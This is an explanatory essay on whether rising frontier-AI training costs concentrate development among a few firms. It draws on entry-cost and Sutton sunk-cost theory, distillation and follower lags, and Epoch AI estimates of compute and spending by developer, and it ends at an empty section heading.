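# Rising training costs and how many developers can reach the AI frontier

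## The claim that few can afford frontier AI, and the terms it uses

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. The term includes systems such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write, program and reason across many subjects, but excludes a program that only plays chess, however well. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models. Training them has become very expensive, and since about 2024 researchers, journalists and international bodies have argued that only a handful of firms and states will be able to afford it. Meanwhile, it has become much cheaper to match any level of capability that somebody has already reached.

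There is no agreed cut-off for how close a model must be to the best one to count as frontier. One count might include only the best model each month, and another any model up to a year behind it, so a number of "frontier developers" means little unless the cut-off is given.

### What a training run consumes

Frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a very large amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by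 more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples, human ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards for solving problems whose solutions a program can check.

Compute is the computing power used to develop, train or run models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers buy or rent chips in large numbers.

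The cost of entry, meaning everything an organisation must spend to become a frontier developer, is well above the price of the final training run. Staff pay made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models that researchers at Stanford and the non-profit Epoch AI examined, according to TIME's 2024 article on their study, *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development as a whole accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute.

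Developers pay these sums because capability has tended to rise with compute. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, and the gains have followed "scaling laws", in which a tenfold increase in training compute improves performance on a range of tasks by a roughly predictable amount. This pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is still only a pattern in past data, and it predicts technical scores, not what customers will pay. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. The later GPT-5 probably took less training compute and beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests. This is an example of algorithmic progress, which means improving methods so that less compute is needed to reach the same capability. Developers have also found that they can increase capability after training by running a model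 for longer on each question.

### The claim as a chain

By 2024, much of the current argument that these costs would limit frontier development to a few companies was already in place. Ben Cottier, the Epoch AI researcher who led the cost study, told TIME that the price of the largest training runs was growing two- to threefold a year, and warned that only very well-funded companies would be able to compete. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave the fullest official version of the argument. According to the report, developing a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but large firms could spread that sum over more customers and train their next models on the data those customers generated. A few companies would therefore "likely dominate decision-making" about the technology.

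Spelled out, the claim runs:

1. The cost of entry to the frontier keeps rising.
2. As it rises, fewer organisations can pay.
3. Frontier development therefore concentrates in those few.
4. Competition between developers, the job of regulating them and their incentive to race all change as a result.

Developers choose to spend more on training because they expect a return, and the increases could stop. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and they list energy and data among the inputs that could run short. If spending by the leading developers levelled off, the others would gain time to catch up. Algorithmic progress alone does not have the same effect, because a leader can put the savings into a stronger model.

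Rising costs do not necessarily mean that fewer organisations can pay, though people often write as if they did. If a price triples, an organisation whose budget also triples can still pay it. The number that can pay depends on how many can raise the money, and the sums have grown enormously. Meta has announced infrastructure plans of $65 billion, and OpenAI of $500 billion. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, counts eight developers at what it calls the AI economic frontier, compared with only two developers three years earlier. Costs rose throughout that period, so the increase is evidence against the claim. I would not call it a refutation, because the OECD defines its frontier by quality and price together, and a developer can presumably earn a place by being cheap. There has also been movement towards fewer developers. In March 2024 most of the leadership and staff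 of Inflection AI, a well-funded start-up, left for Microsoft, its biggest investor.

Even if few developers can afford to train frontier models, others may get close without that expense. A fast follower is a developer that matches frontier capability some months later, usually at lower cost. Its lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability level and the follower's model matching it. Followers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Followers can also start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead of training from scratch. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can bring followers closer to the frontier but cannot directly advance it. A six-month lag may not matter to a company choosing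 a chatbot, but it may matter a great deal to a government worried about a rival's cyber capabilities.

The step from concentration to its consequences has the least support, though it seems an easy one. A small number of sellers can still compete hard if the market is contestable, meaning that new firms can enter and displace the leaders. Having few developers may give governments more governance leverage, the ability to steer frontier AI by acting on a few actors or inputs. One way to use it is through compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models above a stated number of training FLOP. But a handful of very rich firms may also be harder to regulate. Racing can also continue in a concentrated market, since it takes only two developers. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, whether it has three rivals or thirty.

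### Dearer at the frontier, cheaper behind it

Much of the case against the claim rests on the falling cost of a fixed capability. The phrase can mean the cost, at a given date, of training a model that reaches a stated level of performance, or the cost of using one. The difference matters because a firm can cheaply use a model it could not afford to train.

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability can fall while the cost of training the best models rises. Suppose the best model in year 0 costs $100 million to train, the leading developers triple their spending every year, and the cost of reaching any given level falls by two-thirds every year.

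| Year | Cost of that year's frontier model | Cost of matching the year-0 model | Best model that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | Year-0 frontier |
| 2 | $900 million | $11 million | Year-1 frontier |
| 4 | $8.1 billion | $1.2 million | Year-2 frontier |

By year 4 almost nobody can afford the new frontier model, though even a small company can afford the old one. A developer with a steady budget of $100 million builds better models every year but still falls further behind. It is one year behind in year 2 and two years behind in year 4. A developer that kept its budget at a tenth of the leaders' would stay about a year behind for as long as the trends lasted.

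If frontier spending grows by a factor *g* each year and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *d*, a follower that spends a fraction *f* of the leaders' current spending lags them by ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g* × *d*) years. With *f* at one tenth and both rates at three, the lag is 1.05 years. A faster fall in costs shortens the lag but does not eliminate it, and a follower keeps pace only if its budget grows along with the leaders'. The formula understates the lag by assuming that methods spread at once and that money is the only obstacle, but it also leaves out distillation, which would shorten the lag. The real rates are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues put growth in development costs at about 3.5-fold a year, and gains in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold.

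The second and latest International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, also gave the opposing trend more weight than Bengio's first edition had in January 2025. According to the report, distillation and methods for spreading training over several sites have made many projects less dependent on large, centralised compute, and increasingly let poorer actors build powerful systems. The report also found that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models had narrowed, to less than a year by its estimate.

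The new edition omits the 2025 section on market concentration because its scope has narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of capability. It also drops several other topics, including privacy and copyright. The omission is not a retraction, since the new edition still puts the cost of a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars and still warns of single points of failure, where a fault in one widely used model spreads to every product that depends on it.

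The 2025 argument had less support than its wording suggested. Bengio described market shares in general-purpose AI as highly concentrated, but the two charts in that section showed training costs and shares of the cloud computing market, not market shares in AI models.

### Compute, capability, sales and control

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of something. Writers on AI often don't specify whether they mean compute, capability, sales or control, and one of these can become more concentrated without the others doing so.

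Computing power looks very concentrated by country. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to The Next Web (2026), which reported on the work of a United Nations scientific panel. The panel's July 2026 report is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive version in 2027. The preliminary report is the newest official statement of the worry that few will control powerful AI, which concerns states as much as firms. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary, warns of powerful systems in the hands of "very few governments and companies". The chips behind almost all AI computing power come from a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

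Frontier developers were using less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. It calls its estimates for the developers tentative and thinks the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI may grow quickly.

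On capability, Stanford HAI finds frontier systems "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations". In its chapter on performance, it also finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. These findings can both be true if a few organisations lead and their models perform similarly. The leading organisations may also change quickly, as the OECD finds that a stay at its economic frontier lasts only a few months.

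Economists commonly measure the concentration of sales with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. Five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20², or 2,000. One firm with 60% and four with 10% each give 3,600 + 400, or 4,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index describes a single moment, so a market can score 4,000 every year and have a new leader each time. A more basic problem for AI is that data on market shares are hard to get.

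Control is the power to decide what a model may do, who may use it and on what terms. A developer can keep control of its model even when thousands of other firms sell products that run on it. An open-weight release spreads control even though one company paid for the training, because that company cannot recall the copies. Ownership also complicates counting who has control. In 2024 TIME described OpenAI and Anthropic as smaller companies with the backing of the technology giants. A count of who can train a frontier model would list them separately from their backers, but a count of who holds control might not.

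## What economic theory says about fixed costs and the number of developers

The claim that few developers can afford to build frontier AI draws on an older idea about other industries. A training run is a fixed cost, meaning the developer pays for it once, whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. The marginal cost is the cost of answering one more question, which takes a little electricity and chip time. When the fixed cost is large and the marginal cost is small, big firms have an advantage.

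Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training, and each answer then costs a tenth of a cent to produce. A developer that sells a trillion answers spends $2 billion, or 0.2 cents per answer. One that sells 100 billion answers spends $1.1 billion, or 1.1 cents per answer. At a price of half a cent, the larger developer makes money and the smaller one loses money. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, pointed out that a developer can also spread the training cost over many lines of business, because the same model can plan holidays and find errors in computer code. They expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated.

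Some legal scholars suspect that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the answer depends on the ratio of fixed cost to demand, not on the size of the fixed cost alone. They are right about that. A single firm always avoids the cost of a second training run, but a single firm would also avoid duplicate development costs in nearly any software market, and many software markets have several firms.

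### How many firms a market can hold

Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product, and its price falls in a straight line as their total output *Q* rises: *P* = *a* − *bQ*. Each firm pays *F* to enter and *c* for every unit it makes. It chooses its output *q*, taking its rivals' output as given.

Before paying *F*, a firm earns (*a* − *bQ* − *c*) × *q*. Selling one more unit brings in the margin *a* − *bQ* − *c* but lowers the price of the firm's other units, which costs it *bq*. Profit is highest when the two amounts are equal. Since all *n* firms make the same choice, *Q* = *nq*, and so *q* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ *b*(*n* + 1). The margin equals *bq*, so each firm earns *bq*² = *S*/(*n* + 1)², where *S* = (*a* − *c*)²/*b*.

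*S* measures the size of the market. If the number of customers doubles, *b* halves and *S* doubles. New firms enter as long as *S*/(*n* + 1)² covers *F*, and entry stops when the two are equal:

*n* = √(*S*/*F*) − 1

| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms the market supports | HHI with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 16 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 1,111 |
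| 1,600 | 16 | 9 | 1,111 |

In the third row the formula gives 1.5, which rounds down to one firm. If a second firm entered, each would earn 100/9, or about 11, which does not cover the cost of 16.

The last two rows matter most for AI. A sixteenfold rise in the fixed cost removes eight of the nine firms if the market stays the same size, and none if the market also grows sixteenfold. If the fixed cost triples every year while the market only doubles, a market that starts with nine firms can support only two after five years.

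A market also has to more than double in size before it can support a second firm, because the newcomer lowers the price as well as taking some of the customers. Bresnahan and Reiss (1987) use the term entry threshold for the market size at which a firm's earnings just cover its fixed cost. In the model above, the threshold is 4*F* for the first firm, 9*F* for the second and 16*F* for the third.

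Goldstein and Salib compare a speculative training cost of $1 billion for GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025, and conclude that fixed costs do not shut rivals out. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a version of the formula that assumes customers spend the same total whatever the price. The number of firms is then √(*S*/*F*), where *S* is total sales and *F* is the entry cost. Yearly sales of $13 billion and a yearly entry cost of $1 billion would support only three firms. Adding other developers' sales would raise the number, and adding research, failed experiments and salaries to the entry cost would lower it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, and attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth. But research is a fixed cost too, and a developer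 that stopped paying for it would soon fall behind the frontier.

The result also depends on how hard firms compete. If firms with identical products compete on price, they undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, and none recovers the cost of its training run. A firm that foresees this stays out. Fierce price competition can therefore leave fewer firms in the long run, although customers gain while it lasts. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes AI as close to this condition in late 2024, when the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

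### When firms choose the size of the cost

So far, *F* has been a cost set by technology, like the price of a factory. But a developer that spends $1 billion on training a model chooses to do so, because a better model wins customers. The economist John Sutton built a theory on this difference in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007; first published in 1991). A sunk cost is one a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sutton calls it exogenous if technology sets it, and endogenous if firms choose it to make customers want their product more.

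Suppose an improvement costs $1 billion and lets a developer earn $10 more from each customer. The developer would lose money on it with 50 million customers, but 500 million customers would bring in an extra $5 billion. As the market grows, the improvement becomes worth its cost and serious rivals have to match it, which raises the cost of competing. Revenue that could have supported new entrants goes toward better products instead.

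In Ford and Stern's example of Sutton's model, the market supports about three firms when it reaches a size of 1,000, and from then on they compete by spending on quality. At a size of 10,000, the market would support almost ten firms if the entry cost were constant, but with competition in quality it supports fewer than three. Customers in the example are still better off, because quality rises faster than price.

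The theory applies only where quality comes mainly from fixed spending. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002) compares newspapers with restaurants. The cost of better reporters doesn't depend on how many copies a newspaper sells, so a good paper can match a bad one's price and take its readers. A restaurant pays for better ingredients with every meal, so a fine French restaurant wouldn't take McDonald's customers even if it sold its food at cost. In the paper's sample of American metropolitan areas, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, averaged 6,922 for newspapers and 162 for restaurants.

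Studies of shops show what happens as a market grows, which those averages don't. Ellickson, in *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, divided nearly all of the United States into 51 regional markets and found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each, whatever its size. Larger regions had more supermarket firms, but the extra ones ran low-quality stores. In Chile, Román's *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* found that concentration was lower in larger markets for retail trades less likely to have endogenous sunk costs, but not for supermarkets. Sutton's own evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries, with advertising as the main endogenous cost. A second book extended the approach to technology, according to a review in Times Higher Education, *Technological concentrations* (2000). Chip manufacturing is one industry that seems to fit.

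*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) proves an even stronger result for markets in which all customers would choose the same product if every product sold at cost. Only a limited number of firms can survive in such a market. The limit depends on customers' tastes and incomes, and once the market has reached it, cheaper entry does not raise it. If frontier AI were such a market, the falling cost of reaching a given capability would not let more firms survive. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) develops the implication that some industries must stay concentrated however large the economy becomes.

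### How well frontier AI fits

Most of a frontier model's quality comes from training and research, which are fixed costs like those of a newspaper. But developers can also improve answers by running a model for longer on each question, and that cost recurs with every use, like a restaurant's ingredients. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, consume far more text per task, so using AI may become more expensive even as the price of each unit of text falls. The more quality depends on spending on each use, the more room there is for cheap, mediocre models.

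Customers do not all agree on which model is best. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024 the top-ranked ChatGPT model had only a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked model when users compared their answers. Goldstein and Salib write that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have different strengths and styles, and that some customers may be willing to pay for more than one. Last year's model is also good enough for many everyday tasks. These facts weaken the Shaked and Sutton limit, which holds only if customers agree on which product is best.

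The OECD counted 47 developers offering language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. This increase is consistent with Sutton's theory if the newcomers resemble Ellickson's low-quality stores. The rise from two to eight developers at the OECD's economic frontier is harder to reconcile with the theory, unless most of them got there by offering low prices.

A bigger problem is that the theory describes a settled industry in which sales cover costs, whereas frontier developers still make losses and rely on investors who expect large profits later. The present number of developers may therefore reflect investors' hopes more than what the market can support. On balance, Sutton's account fits the top of the market, where customers pay for the best model and developers spend to supply it, much better than the market as a whole.

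### Korinek and Vipra's forces for and against concentration

Sutton's theory leaves open whether a few leaders will share the market or one will take it all. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where a first mover attracted many rivals and all of them lost money for years, until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. They call this market tipping. Economies of scale and scope make tipping more likely in AI, as does customers' reluctance to switch.

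User data may also push the market towards concentration, through the loop that Bengio described in 2025, in which customers' data improve the next model. Korinek and Vipra give this loop limited weight because such data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that extra data can favour the laggard if its value diminishes quickly enough. Goldstein and Salib dismiss the loop almost entirely, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems in virtual environments. Engineers build these environments, with little contribution from users. This is a good argument against the data loop, but it does not help the case against concentration as much as they suppose. Building environments is a fixed cost that developers choose to take on to raise quality, and in Sutton's theory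 such costs lead to concentration.

Researchers want to run large experiments and work with other strong researchers, so they tend to go to developers with more compute. A new developer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from a leader. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one sooner. Of the forces they list, this one could most easily turn a small group of leaders into a monopoly, because a small lead could keep growing if progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

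Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and builds the models into its office software. Such a company can deny rivals chips, data or customers. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was also developing models that would compete with OpenAI's. The OECD adds that companies can also shut out rivals by giving only selected companies access to the most capable models. However, a company that makes its own inputs does not pay a supplier's mark-up, so it may charge less.

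Korinek and Vipra also consider the growth of the market, which could offset these forces. They argue that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as investment requirements rise, but that better models should also enlarge the market. They do not know whether the market or the required investment will grow faster, so they leave open whether *S*/*F*, the ratio on which the free-entry result depends, will rise or fall. They suspect that rising investment requirements had already driven three start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, into deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024.

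New developers have reached the frontier despite high fixed costs. Elon Musk's company xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra say shows how contestable the frontier is "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Almost nobody meets that condition. Still, Korinek and Vipra have seen the field grow since September 2023, when they described a market in which no other model matched GPT-4. By November 2024 they counted 16 developers whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4, although OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue.

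### Imitation and the money for the next model

Followers make the frontier less exclusive but may also make it less profitable. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop, and followers match it after six months, when competition drives its price down to running costs. The developer must recover the $3 billion in those first six months, which takes $500 million a month above running costs. If the next model costs $9 billion and the lag stays the same, the developer needs $1.5 billion a month.

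Goldstein and Salib argue that this window is short. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given capability halves every eight months. They also argue that, because large increases in compute bring modest gains in performance, a follower can spend far less and perform almost as well. They welcome this because it keeps prices low, but developers have to fund the next frontier model from sales at those same low prices.

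The free-entry formula suggests that imitation need not increase the number of frontier developers, although people sometimes take this argument to predict that it will. With *S* = 100 and *F* = 4, four firms can pay for frontier development. If imitators take half the earnings, *S* falls to 50, and only two firms can pay the same cost. Four firms can survive only if each cuts its spending to 2. Imitation should therefore slow spending at the frontier, reduce the number of developers willing to lead, or both. Slower spending would help followers catch up, so the number of frontier developers may well rise if followers are counted, but the number that pay for new frontier models themselves need not.

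Economic theory gives some reason to doubt even that spending would slow. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* (1998) models firms that limit their research because each expects its rivals to escalate if it spends more. This restraint can last when firms keep the benefits of their own research, but it breaks down when rivals can readily use one another's results, so weaker patent protection can increase investment. However, the model concerns firms that would otherwise restrain one another, and there is little sign of such restraint in frontier AI spending.

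Goldstein and Salib rely on a different theory, for which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In their account, innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to keep innovating but not so much that they cannot profit from their innovations. They think AI may be near that point, with roughly four firms at the frontier earning temporary profits until followers arrive. But they do not estimate whether those profits would cover the next training run. In their scenario for 2045, four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year but a profit margin of only 1%, or $100 billion. Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of this decade. Each of the four companies would need ten years of profits to pay for one.

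Leaders have ways to protect their income. The 2026 essay *Up the Stack* describes a "commodity trap" for AI developers, whose models are similar and whose customers can switch cheaply, and warns that the way developers escape it could lock in business customers. A developer with another source of profit can also keep funding training after its models stop making money. Google has search advertising, and Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned its money from social media. If imitation removes the profit from selling models, such companies may be the last ones willing to train at the frontier. Imitation would then lead to a concentrated frontier, contrary to the argument that it prevents concentration.

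### Observations that would separate the theories

| Theory | What should happen as the market grows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost set by technology | More developers at the frontier, each spending about as much as before | Spending per developer rises with sales, while the number of leaders stays flat |
| Sutton's competition in quality | The same small number of leaders, each spending more, perhaps with a growing fringe | The number of leaders keeps rising even though all of them spend heavily on quality |
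| Market tipping | One developer's share of sales and its lead in capability both increase | Leaders keep changing places and customers move with them |
| Imitation removes the profit | Frontier spending grows more slowly than sales, especially where followers catch up fast | Spending paid for out of model sales keeps pace as the lag shortens |

In every row, it matters who pays for the spending, because investors or an advertising business can keep a developer at the frontier for years after model sales have stopped justifying it. The most informative figure would be what each developer earns from a model before followers match it, compared with the full cost of developing the next one.

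Sutton's theory is harder to test in AI than in groceries. Ellickson could compare 51 separate regions, but frontier developers sell much the same models worldwide, so researchers have to compare different years, between which methods, prices and investor sentiment also change. Román's approach partly avoids this problem. If Sutton is right, the number of serious sellers should stay small in uses where customers pay for the best model, such as difficult programming, and should grow with sales in uses where an older model is good enough.

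## Spending and compute records: what frontier training takes and who has it

Cottier's warning to TIME about who could afford to compete came from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which forecast that the largest training runs would each cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. With 2027 a few weeks away, the study's conclusion about funding has held up rather well. But the cost of a single run has become a poor guide to the cost of entry, because final runs are only a small part of what the leading developers spend.

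### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues examined 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive to train when it was released. Because chips can be reused, they counted only the value the chips lost during each training run, plus electricity. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they also priced training at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high but almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year.

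GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive model in the study at $40 million. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from there, they would reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. The low and high ends of the interval for the growth rate give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion, so the forecast was imprecise even if the trend continued.

Two other figures in the study matter more to a developer hoping to enter the field. The hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the hardware value used up by the training run. The study also estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, once experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning are included.

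It is hard to know whether any training run has cost a billion dollars, because Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. Cottier and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost far less, a few tens of millions of dollars, and had used less than 10^26 FLOP, though future models would be much bigger.

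### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. To the surprise of people who track compute, the post also showed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong that treats the news mainly as a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

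Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, which the post's figures illustrate. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3, but it scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can evidently raise capability a good deal without a larger pretrained model.

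The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, and Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the LessWrong thread, suspects that Mythos and Fable, the strongest Claude models, went over 10^26. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the next model, whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. These are an outsider's rough guesses, and Nesov had just lowered an earlier estimate for the Opus models because of the disclosure.

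A model that is cheap to train may also depend on an expensive one. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 by distillation. If so, counting only the compute used to train Opus 4.8 would leave out the compute used to train Mythos 5. Kaplan's figure covers only one company, and OpenAI and Google may train on a quite different scale.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

An H100 chip has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which roughly halves the speed, and chips also spend time waiting for data. A reasonable allowance is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip. Then:

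10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $140 million

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish the run in 29 days. The run's cost depends heavily on the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) collects evidence on that price.

| Source of the compute | Price per H100-equivalent hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
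|---|---|---|
| Google's own chips, estimated | under $1 | under $70 million |
| Three-year rental, August 2025 | about $1.30 | $90 million |
| One-year rental, late 2024 | a little over $2 | about $150 million |
| Google's rental from SpaceX, from October 2026 | about $4.50 | $310 million |

The last price comes from a deal in which Google pays SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. Epoch AI treats these as equivalent to around 280,000 H100s. The price suggests that large blocks of new capacity were scarce in 2026.

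At $2 an hour, Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 comes to about $420 million and the guess for the delayed model to about $2.1 billion. Cottier and colleagues got costs about twice as high using rental prices as they did using their main method, so the delayed model would cost around $1 billion by the main method. The billion-dollar run may well arrive close to its forecast date, though at Anthropic it would be the largest model rather than the typical release.

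### What the barrier consists of

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That would pay for about 360 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each. OpenAI is training far fewer frontier models than that, so most of the money must go to something other than these runs, even if the largest are several times bigger.

In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users and half to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, experiments and other research used more of the research and development compute than final training runs did. If the 2026 budget splits the same way, research and development will get $25 billion, and a $1 billion final training run would use 4% of that.

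A newcomer can let the cost of serving users grow with its sales, but it has to do the research first. It must find the data and methods needed to turn 10^26 FLOP into a frontier model, and Kaplan's figures suggest that methods account for much of the recent improvement. An outsider with $140 million could rent the chips for a run of that size and still not know how to use them well.

Compute is only part of research spending. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including roughly $8 billion on compute. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion that year on a category of central expenses that consists mostly of AI research. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in all of 2025 and planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

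xAI got in for less. In 2024 its research and development cost under $1.2 billion, a figure that includes spending on the social network X, and it put about $6 billion into its first large data centre. But the leaders' budgets have since moved. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase, and Brockman's figure for 2026 would triple it again. The growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for single runs has turned out to describe OpenAI's whole compute budget better than it describes the typical Claude model.

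This evidence supports the claim that only well-funded organisations could continue. The barrier for others is a research programme that costs billions of dollars a year, rather than the price of the final training run. Such a programme needs a large fleet of chips available throughout and backers who will pay before there is much revenue.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users together.

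| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own statement of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's stock of chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
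| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's stock of chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images |

OpenAI's figure is one of the most reliable. The company reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this, using how much power each Nvidia model needs and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million.

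The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, which is not an ideal source because the two companies are rivals. The figure implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google design themselves.

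The estimate for DeepMind starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. About 69% of them were probably installed and running, and DeepMind's work perhaps used 46% of those, or 1.58 million. The 46% is largely guesswork, and Epoch AI would not be surprised by anything from a third to two-thirds. Meta's figure is uncertain for the same reason, because Meta does not disclose how it divides its chips between frontier models and the selection of posts and advertisements.

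The order of the five is therefore uncertain, but the spread is fairly narrow. By the median estimates, OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI chose the five for their compute and warns that they may not lead in model quality.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock was roughly 20 million, but chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five would then have had 38% to 51% of that running capacity. The upper figure is probably too high, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, so Epoch AI's finding that the five had less than half still holds. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller language model developers, people running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

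A newcomer could in principle bid for some of those chips, but it would compete with companies whose demand is growing faster than supply. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

### Owning chips and renting them

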